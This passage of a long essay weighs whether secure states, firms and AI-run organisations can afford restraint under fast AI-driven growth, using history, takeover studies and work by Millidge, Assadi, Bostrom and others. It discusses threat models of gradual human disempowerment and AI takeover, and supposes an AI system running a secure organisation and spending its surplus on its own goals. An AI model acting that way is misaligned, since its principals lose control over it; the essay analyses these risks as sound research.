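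Most people today live mainly on wages, and defending their property does not protect their wages. Suppose a family earns 60 units a year from work and 5 from savings. Machines then reduce its wage to nothing, while economic growth raises the income from its savings tenfold. The family now has 50 units instead of 65. In this example, only families that got more than a tenth of their income from savings end up with more. A secure country could tax the winners to compensate the rest, provided the winners and their machines are within its borders. If it has kept its own farms and workshops, its people could also keep employing each other at their old standard of living.

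An actor that falls behind may stop producing goods for itself long before it has to rely on its own production. For example, a country that can buy better medicines from a rival has little reason to maintain its own drug factories. Once those have closed and the skilled workers have retired, the supplier can raise its prices or refuse to sell. The country might then be worse off than if it had never traded, even though each purchase was a good bargain. The problem is worse if its defences also depend on foreign parts.

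People can also leave. If 2 per cent of the population emigrates each year and nobody replaces them, half are gone after 35 years. East Germany lost nearly three million people to the West between 1949 and 1961, and then built a wall to stop them. Most of those who left presumably thought they were better off, so the harm was to the state. But for a community whose main aim is to hand on a way of life, losing its young people may matter more than losing any territory. Population growth can also make people poorer. If the bloc's holdings grow tenfold and its population twentyfold, each member has half as much as before.

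A shrinking share can also mean less influence over things that no one can keep to themselves, such as the atmosphere, satellite orbits and technical standards. Votes in the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in difficulty, partly reflect the size of each member's economy. A country that becomes a hundredth as important to its partners has less to offer them in any negotiation. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers the tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, that AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

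Finally, the richer side can pay for changes in the law. Bostrom calls this a subtle form of robbery, in which the faster growers influence governments to favour them unfairly. They might, for instance, get governments to tax land that isn't in its most productive use. A state that makes its own laws can refuse such a tax. Its citizens can't, and neither can a company or community under someone else's laws, so their holdings are safe only as long as the law protects them.

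### Whether owning capital is enough

Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that if machines do all the work, humanity might live comfortably on the returns from owning them, as many people hope, but would not stay in charge. He compares human owners to the landowning aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which the new industries needed in enormous amounts. Within a century or two they were at best minor players, and in many countries they lost their position peacefully.

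One reason is that the best returns came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and owning the old kind did not guarantee acquiring the new. Owners could not solve this problem by buying a slice of everything. Millidge points out that even now nobody can invest in every start-up, and that fast-growing firms often need little outside money. Many early industrialists bought one mill or mine with a small loan and paid for the next out of its profits.

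Owners also find it hard to capture all the gains from something they don't understand. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could set the rent to take almost everything above the tenant's living costs. He couldn't tell what a factory on the same site would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the profit. Millidge expects AI systems that act for themselves to likewise keep part of what they earn and reinvest it. Managers also know far more about a business than its shareholders do, so people could lose control of their companies well before they lose ownership.

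Even small losses of share add up. If human owners keep 99 per cent of their share in each "economic generation" (the time it takes for new wealth to greatly exceed the old), their share halves after about 69 generations. If they keep only half each time, which Millidge considers closer to experience, they have an eighth left after three. But if the economy grows tenfold in each of those three generations, the same owners end up 125 times as rich. Millidge agrees that people might live in great abundance while their share tends to zero, so on his account the main harm is losing control of the future.

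The aristocracy's decline was also absolute, though no foreign army had threatened its land. Farm rents in Britain fell from the late 1870s, when steamships and railways brought cheap grain from America, and from 1894 Parliament taxed large estates heavily when their owners died. Families with coal under their fields or houses in a growing town did much better than those with only wheat land.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* reports a contrary argument from another essay. If AI does all the work, including starting businesses, and everyone has an equally good AI to advise them on investments, all capital earns the same return, so the relative sizes of today's fortunes never change. Owners would then not fall behind by choosing worse investments, but they would still lose share to AI systems that earn and save for themselves. It therefore matters a great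 deal whether machines can own property. If they can't, whatever share one human owner loses goes to another, and humanity as a whole keeps its share.

Millidge would therefore prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He sees little direct commercial reason to build them, but fears that companies might do so gradually by giving their systems more independence. Taxes could also offset a gradual loss of wealth to AI owners. If human owners lost 1 per cent of their share to AI owners in each generation, they could stay at 90 per cent by taking back 9 per cent of the AI owners' wealth each time. Millidge expects people's political power on Earth to outlast their economic power, so such taxes seem plausible in the early stages.

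Political power may also weaken. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues, much as *Gradual Disempowerment* does, that societies will have less reason to care about people once machines can replace their labour. Owners may also lose track of what they own. According to *Keeping capital is the challenge*, cheap and convincing fakes will make it harder for owners to prove ownership or check that they are receiving all the income they are owed. A secure actor can by definition resist forgery, but it may still not understand the accounts of a company run by machines, even if every entry is honest.

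### Why the rich might respect the property of the idle

Assadi is more hopeful about owners who produce nothing. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), he said that AI systems with lasting goals should have the right to earn wages and own property, because they would then have a stake in the security of everyone's property. (Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.) His example is Alaska, where property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide it among themselves, but he says they don't because every other state would realise it might be next, and people who expect to lose what they earn stop working and investing.

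Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' "war communism", which began soon after the revolution of 1917, as evidence of the damage mass confiscation does. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation doesn't account for the whole decline.

Filan, the podcast's host, objected that Alaskans are useful and that humans in such an economy wouldn't be. The machines could take property only from those who contribute nothing, so working machines would have no reason to fear being next. Assadi answered that today's workers will be obsolete one day. Suppose there are three generations of AI, each more capable than the last. The weakest still works but expects newer models to replace it eventually. If it helps take the property of useless humans, it sets a precedent for taking its own savings later.

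This argument depends on machines expecting to live off their savings one day, whether because of continuing progress or for some other reason. If technology reached its limits, or if old systems could always buy upgrades, machines might never expect to become useless. Assadi replied that if machines can be upgraded indefinitely, perhaps people can too. Filan thought machines would be much easier to upgrade, because developers can record how a machine was trained and inspect its workings. The argument is also stronger against total confiscation than against a slow series of taxes and regulations, each too small to frighten anyone else.

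### Ignoring one's competitors

A group with its own territory and defences depends less on others respecting the law. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that if defence has a strong enough advantage, actors don't need to cooperate to resist competition, because each can ignore the others. He suggests the Andaman islanders in the Indian Ocean as a possible precedent. They were hunter-gatherers, and the sea protected their way of life, however unproductive it was, because for a long time farmers couldn't sail to the most remote islands.

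The protection ended when ships improved. The British founded a lasting settlement in the Andamans in 1858, and disease killed most of the islanders who had contact with them. The people of North Sentinel Island still live mostly undisturbed, partly because they drive visitors away and partly because India forbids landing. Since their safety depends partly on a stronger neighbour's choice to leave them alone, they are not secure in the strict sense.

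The islanders lived as they wished for thousands of years, but they had no influence on what the rest of humanity became. Assadi argues that ignoring competitors solves the problem only if a group can do so without giving up the chance to determine what happens in the future. Strong defences are enough to meet this condition if the group cares only about its own island's future, but not if it hopes to influence the rest of the world or to settle other stars before its rivals do.

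Assadi uses this possibility in a formula for the probability of what he calls an evolutionary future, one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. (A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied doesn't count.) He finds it hard to see how people could avoid such a future without a world government, strong cooperation among many powers or a strong defensive advantage, so

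P(unchosen future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the previous conditions have failed too. Suppose someone puts the three at 80, 70 and 50 per cent. The product is 28 per cent. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that humanity dies out or AI seizes power first, the figure falls to about 22 per cent.

The result is a lower bound because each of the three conditions makes a chosen future possible but doesn't guarantee it. A world government, for example, could exist and still fail to restrain competition. Assadi uses the calculation to show how confident one must be to dismiss the danger, not to recommend particular numbers. To get the bound below 1 per cent, one must be nearly 80 per cent confident of success at each of the three steps, or 99 per cent confident at one of them.

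In a world of secure actors, the first factor is 1, because nobody rules everyone. The third can be above zero even though defence is strong by assumption, because of Assadi's condition. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a group that ignored its rivals would lose the chance to shape the future, the third factor is 0.6. With a 70 per cent chance that cooperation fails, the bound is then 42 per cent. Strong defence therefore makes an unchosen future unlikely only for those who think they can stay out of the race without losing what they care about.

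### People trapped behind someone else's defences

Strong defence protects rulers who mistreat their subjects as well as it protects anyone else. In 1979 Tanzanian troops drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda, and Vietnamese troops overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Neither government invaded mainly to rescue anyone, but both ended regimes that had killed very large numbers of their own people. If Uganda and Cambodia had been impregnable, both invasions would have failed. But both regimes had attacked their neighbours, and those neighbours would have been spared if they had had strong defences themselves.

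Much depends on how small a group can defend itself. If cheap defences work for a village or a household, people can use them against their own government, and a tyrant may control little beyond his palace. If they work only for whoever controls a large territory, they make the tyrant safer. A mind that runs on somebody else's computer is in the worst position, because the computer's owner can copy it, alter it or prevent it from leaving, and no outsider can intervene.

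Outsiders could still refuse to trade with such an owner, take in anyone who escaped, or offer to buy the captives' freedom, though payment might encourage others to take captives to sell. All these methods work better for an actor with a large share of the world's wealth, since a trading partner that provides 1 per cent of an owner's income has little influence over him. An actor that wants to help people beyond its borders is therefore worse off when it falls behind, even if its own members lack nothing.

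The harm could be large compared with everything else of value. In unpublished work, MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as comparable good things. Suppose a cruel ruler holds 5 per cent of all resources and uses them to cause as much suffering per unit of resources as the rest of the world causes happiness with the other 95 per cent. At a weight of ten, the suffering would cancel more than half the value of everything else.

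### What the winners would do with the rest

If value is proportional to the resources people use well, a group with 1 per cent of the world's wealth should care mostly about how the winners use the other 99 per cent. Even if the group uses its own wealth ideally, the winners can produce as much value by getting about a hundredth as much from each dollar.

Bostrom fears that they would achieve nothing at all. If nobody in the world of his "Mindless Outsourcers" were conscious, that world would be rich but in a sense uninhabited. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines are conscious and their lives go well.

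Hanson is more optimistic about the outcome of competition. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulated human brains, which can copy themselves so easily that competition drives their wages down almost to the cost of running them. Most are copies of a small number of unusually productive people, and they work most of the time. Yet Hanson expects most of them to find their lives worth living, partly because they can enjoy cheap virtual surroundings without hunger or disease. He assumes that nobody yet understands brains well enough to redesign them much. Bostrom's scenario begins once that assumption fails and minds can exchange their parts for standard modules.

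Selection for hard work doesn't by itself determine whether the workers are happy. Assadi observes that digital minds might evolve to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Employers would presumably favour whichever motive made them more productive, and nobody yet knows which would.

Carlsmith asks what of value would be left if power-maximisers won. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep learning, so they couldn't be mindless. Consciousness might come with any mind that can reflect on itself and model the world, so their world might contain a lot of it. Constant competition might also produce a changing variety of creatures and strategies rather than copies of one design. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty. He thinks power-maximisers might cooperate because it benefits them, but that gives them no reason to be kind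 to the weak.

Carlsmith's main reason for pessimism is that two things that usually go together tend to separate when someone pushes hard for only one of them. A factory designed purely for output may happen to be beautiful, but few are. He thinks people shouldn't simply let unlimited competition run, because it could plausibly end very badly.

The optimists have some support, since evolution and competition produced people who love their children and write music. But as Assadi says, success in competition and moral worth are different properties, and it would be strange if they always coincided. Human kindness evolved in small groups whose members needed each other, and powerful machines might not have that need.

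Even a fairly good result might fall far short of what was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably many times better than almost all others, so winners who weren't aiming for them would be unlikely to find them by accident. On an unbounded view, most of the achievable value would then be lost even if the winners were happy. But the same would be true if the restrained bloc won and used the stars for something merely pleasant.

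## What protected states and firms have done with their security

No state has yet been secure in the strict sense, but since 1945 most states have run little risk of conquest. In the 1980s and early 1990s, new laws in 30 American states also made it harder to take over a company against its managers' wishes. Both changes made poor performance less likely to end in conquest or takeover, so what states and managers did next is some evidence of whether secure actors can safely exercise restraint.

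### States that nobody conquered

European states once faced something like natural selection. *State Building, the Colonial Legacy and Development*, published by E-International Relations, describes how effective states often absorbed weaker neighbours. The historian Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

This kind of selection nearly stopped after 1945. *State Death*, Fazal's 2007 book on two centuries of invasion and occupation, attributes the change largely to a norm against conquest that the United States upheld. Violent state death still happens, and North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 probably counts. But Fazal, quoted in *what's the difference?* (2022), says that voluntary unions, such as Germany's, and voluntary break-ups, such as Czechoslovakia's, have far outpaced it. Most states that disappear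 now do so because their own leaders or people decide to end them, which defence against attack cannot prevent.

Other governments provided much of this security by choosing not to attack, and they could change their minds. Fazal warned that the norm against conquest might erode if American power or preferences shifted. The norm also protected states' survival better than it protected their governments or all of their land. Soviet troops overthrew Hungary's government in 1956, and Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) treats the norm's effect as a strong claim that needs testing, since nuclear weapons and lasting alliances arrived at about the same time.

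Survival no longer required much ability to govern. Jackson and Rosberg (1982), in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, distinguished empirical statehood, which is having enough power to govern a territory and its people, from juridical statehood, which is being recognised by other states. Several African governments had lost control of much of their territory by 1982, but their states survived because other governments went on recognising them and their borders. Jackson and Rosberg thought this recognition sometimes kept incompetent and corrupt governments in place, as in Zaire.

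Jeffrey Herbst's *States and Power in Africa* (2000) suggests that African rulers after independence could hold the capital, tax imports and exports, and leave remote areas largely ungoverned, because nobody was likely to annex those areas. European kings who feared invasion, by contrast, needed money for armies, so they sent officials into the countryside to count and tax people.

Boaz Atzili argues in *Good Fences, Bad Neighbors* (2012) that fixed borders can also cause wars by keeping weak states weak. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, many of the killers fled to camps in eastern Zaire and raided Rwanda from there, and Zaire's government didn't stop them. Rwanda invaded in 1996 and helped to overthrow Zaire's ruler, Mobutu Sese Seko, the following year. As with Idi Amin's Uganda, perfect defences would have protected the neighbour from attack but might have kept the ruler in power.

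### Misrule and chosen policies

Mobutu used his security to enrich himself and his allies. He ruled Zaire for more than 30 years, and by the end its output per person was less than half its mid-1970s level. In *The Resilience of the African State*, Englebert calls sub-Saharan African states failures "by and large", while noting variation among them. He also considers an end to Western validation of these states, but classes the idea as a policy fantasy.

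Botswana's leaders had the same kind of protection but held regular elections, spent much of the income from diamonds on roads and schools, and did without an army until 1977. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and spent heavily on health and education. Its people now live about as long as people in the much richer United States. When rebels attacked from Nicaragua in 1955, Costa Rica relied on the Organization of American States for help.

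Western Europeans used part of their growing wealth to work less. In 1970 West Germans and Americans worked about the same number of hours a year, but Germans now work about a quarter fewer than Americans, partly because more of them have part-time jobs. This has reduced Germany's output without threatening its existence. But part of Germany's security came from its alliance with the United States. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments raised their military spending sharply.

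Bhutan's government has used its freedom for both restraint and oppression. It limits tourism, and the constitution requires forest to cover at least 60 per cent of the country. In the early 1990s the government drove out about 100,000 Nepali-speaking residents, a large fraction of the population.

In all these cases security gave rulers more choice but didn't determine what they chose. The people of Zaire were worse off for having a ruler who could survive without serving them. So to judge the claim that secure actors can safely show restraint, we need to know who makes each actor's decisions.

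These cases can't show how much of the misrule came from security. African states also inherited arbitrary borders and weak administrations, and many depended on a few exports with unstable prices. South Korea and Taiwan grew fast under serious threat, which fits the idea that governments rule better when they are in danger. But Somalia fought a major war with Ethiopia in 1977 and 1978, and its state later collapsed.

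The comparison with Europe is also biased. Most of Europe's least effective states disappeared, so they don't lower the survivors' average, whereas Zaire survived and is counted. A system that protects weak states will therefore look worse than one that eliminates them, even if people in both suffer equally from bad government.

### Companies shielded from takeover

A hostile takeover happens when a buyer gets control of a company by buying its shares against its managers' wishes, often to replace them. If a buyer acquires a large stake without the board's approval, a business combination law stops the buyer from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years. Buyers in the 1980s often planned to pay for a takeover by selling the company's assets, so these laws made many takeovers harder to finance and protected managers more than owners.

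Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when their companies are better protected. States passed the laws at different times, and each law applied to companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were. Suppose two factories in New York belong to different companies, one incorporated in Delaware and the other in California. The factories face the same local economy, but only the Delaware company gained protection when Delaware passed its law in 1988. If the two factories then develop differently, the law is a possible cause.

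The study applied this comparison to American manufacturing plants between 1976 and 1995, using about 224,000 annual observations. These were its main estimates:

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wages | 7.61 dollars | up 1.3 per cent |
| White-collar wages | not given | up about 4 per cent |
| Chance that a company closes or sells a plant in a given year | 9 per cent | down 2.5 points |
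| Chance that a plant is newly built or bought | 6 per cent | down 1.9 points |
| Plant's productivity rank within its industry | not applicable | down 1.3 percentiles |
| Return on capital | 21 per cent | down 0.8 points |

Protected companies didn't become significantly larger or smaller. Their managers avoided opening plants about as much as they avoided closing them, although many economists had expected unsupervised managers to build empires. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager prefers a quiet life. Closing a plant means facing angry workers, and opening one means learning a new business. Managers may also have raised wages to avoid conflict with workers. Bertrand and Mullainathan's earlier study, *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, found that annual wages rose by 1 to 2 per cent, or about 500 dollars.

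Workers benefited from this, at least those who kept their jobs. But the study found that productivity fell by 1.8 percentiles one year after a law passed and by 2.2 percentiles from the second year onwards. Some theories predict the opposite, that better-treated workers will become productive enough to pay for their higher wages. The data can't show whether the gap would eventually have stopped growing.

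Competition for customers seems to limit how much managers slacken when they are protected from takeover. Giroud and Mueller (2009) studied the same 30 laws in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* and found that return on assets fell by 0.6 percentage points on average, from about 7.4 per cent. It fell by 1.5 points in the fifth of industries where a few companies most dominated sales, and by 0.1 in the most competitive fifth. Wages and overheads rose only in the less competitive industries.

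A company that is safe from takeover can still go bankrupt, so its managers can't neglect its customers for long if those customers can go elsewhere. A secure state is more like a company with little competition. It may lose trade and people, but nobody can close it down. By analogy, secure states probably have more room than most companies to be generous or neglectful.

### Doubts about the takeover studies

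The laws may not have changed managers' security as much as these studies assume. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, point out that 38 states had earlier, very strong anti-takeover laws until the Supreme Court effectively invalidated them in 1982. A company in Massachusetts was well protected from 1976 to 1982, poorly protected for some years, and protected again from 1989. A study that treats every year before 1989 as unprotected therefore misclassifies the years from 1976 to 1982.

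Bertrand and Mullainathan partly answer this objection. When they used only data from 1987 onwards, five years after the earlier laws had lost their force, they still found fewer openings and closures and the same fall in productivity. The rise in production workers' wages shrank to 0.7 per cent.

Companies could also protect themselves without a business combination law. Many had a poison pill, a plan that makes a takeover extremely expensive by letting every shareholder except the hostile buyer buy new shares at a discount. Delaware's highest court upheld such plans in 1985. Other states passed laws allowing them, and also passed several other kinds of anti-takeover law.

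Some companies obtained the laws for themselves. In July 1987 the oil company Mesa Petroleum announced plans to buy a stake in Boeing, and within two weeks Washington State had passed a business combination law. Karpoff and Wittry list at least 46 companies that promoted anti-takeover laws. If such a company later did badly, the cause might have been the trouble that had attracted the buyer rather than the law.

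Karpoff and Wittry repeated tests of seven outcomes, including profitability, investment and debt, taking these complications into account. The effect of business combination laws became statistically insignificant for four of the seven. For five, the main effect was among companies that had lobbied for the laws. But profitability was still lower under some other forms of protection, including poison pill laws. The criticism therefore weakens the case for using business combination laws as a test more than it weakens the idea that protected managers perform worse. The published version, *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018), argues that a company's legal context can change a study's conclusions.

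Baker (2021), in *Do State Antitakeover Provisions Matter?*, argues that the usual statistical method can mislead because it sometimes compares companies that have just gained protection with companies that gained it years before. Suppose protection reduces productivity by 1 per cent every year, and one company gains it in 1985 and another at the start of 1989. Both lose 1 per cent during 1989, so comparing them for that year suggests that the new law did nothing. In other cases, such comparisons can show an effect that doesn't exist. Using newer methods that avoid them, Baker found no reliable effect of the laws on common measures of company performance.

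Another reason for caution is that researchers who test enough outcomes will find some effects by chance. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) counted 114 outcomes that researchers had examined using business combination laws. Earlier studies had reported significant effects on 73, but only 28 passed a stricter test that accounted for the number of outcomes tested.

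Baker thinks the laws may have added little protection, because any board could adopt a poison pill when it needed one. In that case, managers were already fairly secure before the laws, and the studies compare one group of protected companies with another. We would then expect the studies to find little or no effect, however security changes managers' behavior. Baker's result therefore doesn't show that secure managers behave just as well as insecure ones.

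### Companies owned by foundations

A few large companies, including the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the Danish brewer Carlsberg, have been almost impossible to take over for decades, because a foundation holds a controlling share of the votes and doesn't intend to sell. These foundations have no owners to demand higher profits, and many give much of their income to science or charity. If security from takeover ruined companies, we would expect to see the damage in companies like these.

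Foundation ownership, which can protect a company from hostile takeover, doesn't seem to make it perform worse. In 2004 Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that Danish listed companies owned by foundations performed no worse than others. Later work by Thomsen and colleagues found that such companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer. Borrowing less may reduce profits somewhat in good years, but it makes failure in a bad year less likely.

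The comparison favours foundations, however, because founders usually give a foundation a company that has already succeeded. Studying only the companies that survived can also hide the risks of restraint. Suppose 100 companies practise restraint and 100 don't, and after 40 years 10 of the first group and 30 of the second remain. If any company that earned less than 5 per cent went bankrupt, the survivors in both groups might be equally profitable, even though restraint had made failure more likely. The finding that foundation-owned companies survive longer is evidence against such an effect, but only if they were no stronger than the others at the start.

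Foundation ownership has made it impossible for anyone to take over Carlsberg or Novo Nordisk, but it hasn't removed competitive pressure. In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation changed its charter, which had required it to own more than half of the brewer's capital, so that the company could issue shares to help pay for a large acquisition. The foundation kept a majority of the votes. Novo Nordisk lost ground to the American company Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs, and in 2025 it replaced its chief executive and announced about 9,000 job cuts.

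### The argument from slack

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on rationality and AI, gave a general reason to expect that restraint can survive competition. In a series of essays that began in December 2019 with *Moloch Hasn't Won*, he argued that competition would eventually destroy everything people value only if it were nearly perfect, with many almost identical rivals, where anyone who gives up even the smallest advantage fails. Most real competition is much weaker, because products differ, customers don't compare every price, and moving or changing supplier is a nuisance. Most actors therefore have some slack, a surplus or freedom of action that they can use for what they value.

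A standard economic model shows where such a surplus can come from. Suppose 100 people live evenly spaced along a ring road, each buys a loaf a day, and each would pay 8 dollars to avoid walking all the way round. If n identical bakeries stand at equal distances and compete on price, each ends up charging

price − cost of a loaf = 8 / n

dollars above its cost. With two bakeries the margin is 4 dollars, so each sells 50 loaves and makes 200 dollars a day. If rent is 50 dollars, the baker has 150 left and could afford to pay generous wages or close one day a week.

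However, the surplus attracts new bakeries. Once there are four, each sells 25 loaves at a margin of 2 dollars and makes 50 dollars, which just covers its rent. Competition is still imperfect because customers prefer the nearest shop, but no slack is left. Slack therefore lasts only if something keeps newcomers out or makes them less efficient.

A secure state has a barrier to entry, because it decides who may settle and do business on its territory. A secure company usually doesn't, because its defences protect its buildings but not its market. Even a state may have to give up part of its surplus, for instance by cutting taxes to keep companies that could move elsewhere.

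Slack can also disappear inside a quite safe organisation, which can have a large surplus while many of the people in it feel they have none. Mowshowitz's series is largely about middle managers in big corporations. He argues that they compete so hard for promotion that they may sacrifice their families, their honesty and finally their judgement.

An actor who spends its surplus still loses share if its rivals reinvest theirs. The argument from slack therefore mainly addresses the fear that actors who practise restraint will be destroyed. It doesn't show that they will keep their influence.

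### Whether the present is unusually forgiving

Assadi also cites some political constitutions and features of world religions as disadvantageous practices that survive. They have lasted for centuries without obviously being the best competitors. But he doubts that the freedom to keep such practices will last, and one of his reasons comes from Hanson's 2009 essay *This Is the Dream Time*.

People today are, on average, far richer than they need to be to survive. If a fixed amount of resources can produce only so much wealth, income per person can't grow forever, and a growing population could eventually reduce it to subsistence again. The period since the industrial revolution would then have been a brief exception, and people would have much less to spend on their values.

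How long average income takes to fall to subsistence depends on how quickly the population grows. Suppose output has stopped growing and average income is 20 times what a person needs to survive. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, income falls to subsistence in ln 20 / 0.01, or about 300 years. If the inhabitants are digital minds whose number doubles every year, it takes a little over four years.

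At current birth rates, the populations of most rich countries would eventually shrink without immigration, so nothing of this kind is happening there now. Hanson's argument requires groups that keep having many children to become a large part of the population. That could take many human generations, but it might happen much sooner among minds that can copy themselves.

Secure borders weaken the argument somewhat. If a crowded neighbour can't take a country's land, the country's people become poor only if they multiply too much or let too many others in. A secure state could therefore keep its slack by limiting its own population. It would need enough power to stop any family, or any copyable mind, from multiplying at the others' expense, and a government could abuse that power. That danger might be smaller in a small community that everyone had chosen to join.

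### What carries over to actors run largely by AI

Human experience since 1945 covers very little growth by the standards of a fast AI economy. World output has grown roughly sixteenfold since 1950, or about four doublings. If some form of restraint had reduced a country's growth rate by a tenth throughout that time, the country would now be about a quarter smaller than an otherwise identical rival. Historians might not notice that gap among the many other differences between countries. By the time the rival had doubled 30 times, the country would be only an eighth of its size. An AI economy that doubled every year would match the world's growth since 1950 in about four years and reach 30 doublings in 30 years.

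Generations of AI systems would also be shorter. Most African states have been independent for two or three human generations, and most managers run a company for only a few years. Both periods are too short for selection to change people's characters much. Companies can replace AI systems within months and run thousands of copies of whichever version performs best, so differences in growth could change the population of decision-makers much faster.

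Being able to copy software would also make rivals easier to imitate. Botswana's neighbours couldn't import its civil service, but an organisation run by software could perhaps install a more successful rival's management system in a day, if the rival would sell it. That might rescue a badly run but secure actor from stagnation. It would also make every form of restraint easier to abandon, since a more productive system without that restraint would always be available. AI developers have already loosened safety commitments because of competition, without having fallen behind first.

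The evidence about who benefits from security probably carries over best to AI systems. Mobutu and the protected American managers had surpluses that their people or shareholders couldn't easily reclaim. An AI system that ran a secure organisation would be in a similar position. It might not want a quiet life, since that preference presumably comes from human tiredness and dislike of conflict. But if its goals differed from those of the people it served, it could spend the surplus on its own goals, and no outsider could remove it by force. If it was loyal, its owners would have more control over the surplus than shareholders have now with human managers.

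*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how leaders depend on people, and that dependence still limits how badly today's protected leaders can behave. Mobutu's unpaid soldiers looted the capital in 1991 and 1993, and in 1997 his army hardly fought for him. A ruler with loyal machines wouldn't have to rely on soldiers who might loot or refuse to fight.

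## Whether secure actors can coordinate before selection decides

Restrained actors could keep their share without giving up their restraint if they persuaded their rivals to adopt it too. They would have to do so while they still had enough influence for their rivals to listen.

### How long selection and agreement take

Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using data on American industry, that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The method uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. If machines did all the work, growth would depend on how quickly industries could make enough factories and equipment to duplicate themselves. For example, if every 100 units of capital produced about 70 units of new capital a year, the economy would double in about a year. Forethought's interview with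 Binder, *how fast is post agi growth*, gives about the same figure even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. The estimate assumes that labour is already free, so it doesn't show when such growth could begin.

Suppose a restrained bloc starts with 90 per cent of the world's wealth. The time it takes to fall to 50 per cent depends on how fast its rivals grow and how much growth it gives up:

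| Rivals' output doubles every | Restraint costs a tenth of growth | Restraint costs half of growth | Bloc grows at only 3 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 730 years | 150 years | never |
| year | 32 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| month | 2.6 years | 6 months | 3 months |

International agreements often take more than a decade. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, 13 years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them. Over 13 years, a world economy that grows by 3 per cent a year expands by a little under half, but one that doubles every year expands more than 8,000-fold. In the faster economy, the bloc would still have 79 per cent of the world's wealth after 13 years if restraint reduced its growth by a tenth, but 9 per cent if restraint reduced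 it by half.

A crisis can speed up agreement. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to settle a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been discussing a ban for years, and they left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad. AI might also speed up diplomacy. Assadi suggests leaders could delegate parts of a complicated negotiation to AI assistants. But the groups that most want an agreement on oversight would probably insist that people read the text before signing, so they would save the least time.

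Bostrom warns that the long run in which restrained powers lose out "may actually be quite short", especially if minds can copy themselves. Assadi points out that rapid technological change can interrupt selection, which is a reason to expect a longer delay. Suppose the rivals' output doubles 64 times, a new technology arrives after every four doublings, and a practice changes its followers' growth rate by a tenth. If the practice slows growth under every technology, followers who start nine times as wealthy as their rivals end up about a ninth as wealthy. If each new technology randomly determines whether the practice speeds or slows growth, most of the gains and losses cancel, and the ratio of the followers' wealth to their rivals' typically changes by a factor of about three.

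This could protect a style of management that suits some machines and not others. It does little for people who stop to rest or to check a decision, because resting and checking take time under almost any technology. Faster invention would not help if growth accelerated equally, because each technology would still last for as many doublings as before. Negotiators may also have less time than the table indicates, because actors can abandon restraint as soon as they expect to lose share.

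### Easier to sign, harder to enforce

Security makes it less dangerous to trust a rival. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 units to each side if both keep it. If being cheated would lead to conquest, at a loss of 1,000 units, a government should sign only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that its rival will comply. If being cheated would only reduce its share slightly, at a loss of 5 units, it needs to be just over one-third sure.

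Security removes some obstacles to agreement. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources accordingly, but the stronger country might use its new resources to make fresh demands. A secure country can refuse those demands. It can also let inspectors see its defences without helping anyone to attack, though they might still learn commercial secrets.

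However, nobody can force a secure actor to keep its word. Small groups sometimes keep agreements without force. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, and each boat moved along by one every day. The fishers enforced the system themselves. But they could see each other's boats, whereas AI companies can't see most of what their rivals do.

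Among countries, the main punishment left is exclusion from trade, which the Montreal Protocol used. From 1990, members banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and from 1993 they banned exports of CFCs to them. Members also restricted imports of refrigerators and air conditioners that contained the gases, so a country that stayed outside risked losing customers for its manufactured goods unless it showed that it was following the rules anyway. To reward joining, members gave developing countries extra time to comply, and in 1990 richer members created a fund to pay developing countries' costs. China and India joined within two years of the fund's creation, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty.

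The Montreal Protocol was unusually easy to keep. Manufacturers developed substitutes at a modest cost, and scientists can measure CFCs in the air without entering anyone's territory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Restraint in the use of AI might cost far more, and scientists could not detect a breach by sampling the air.

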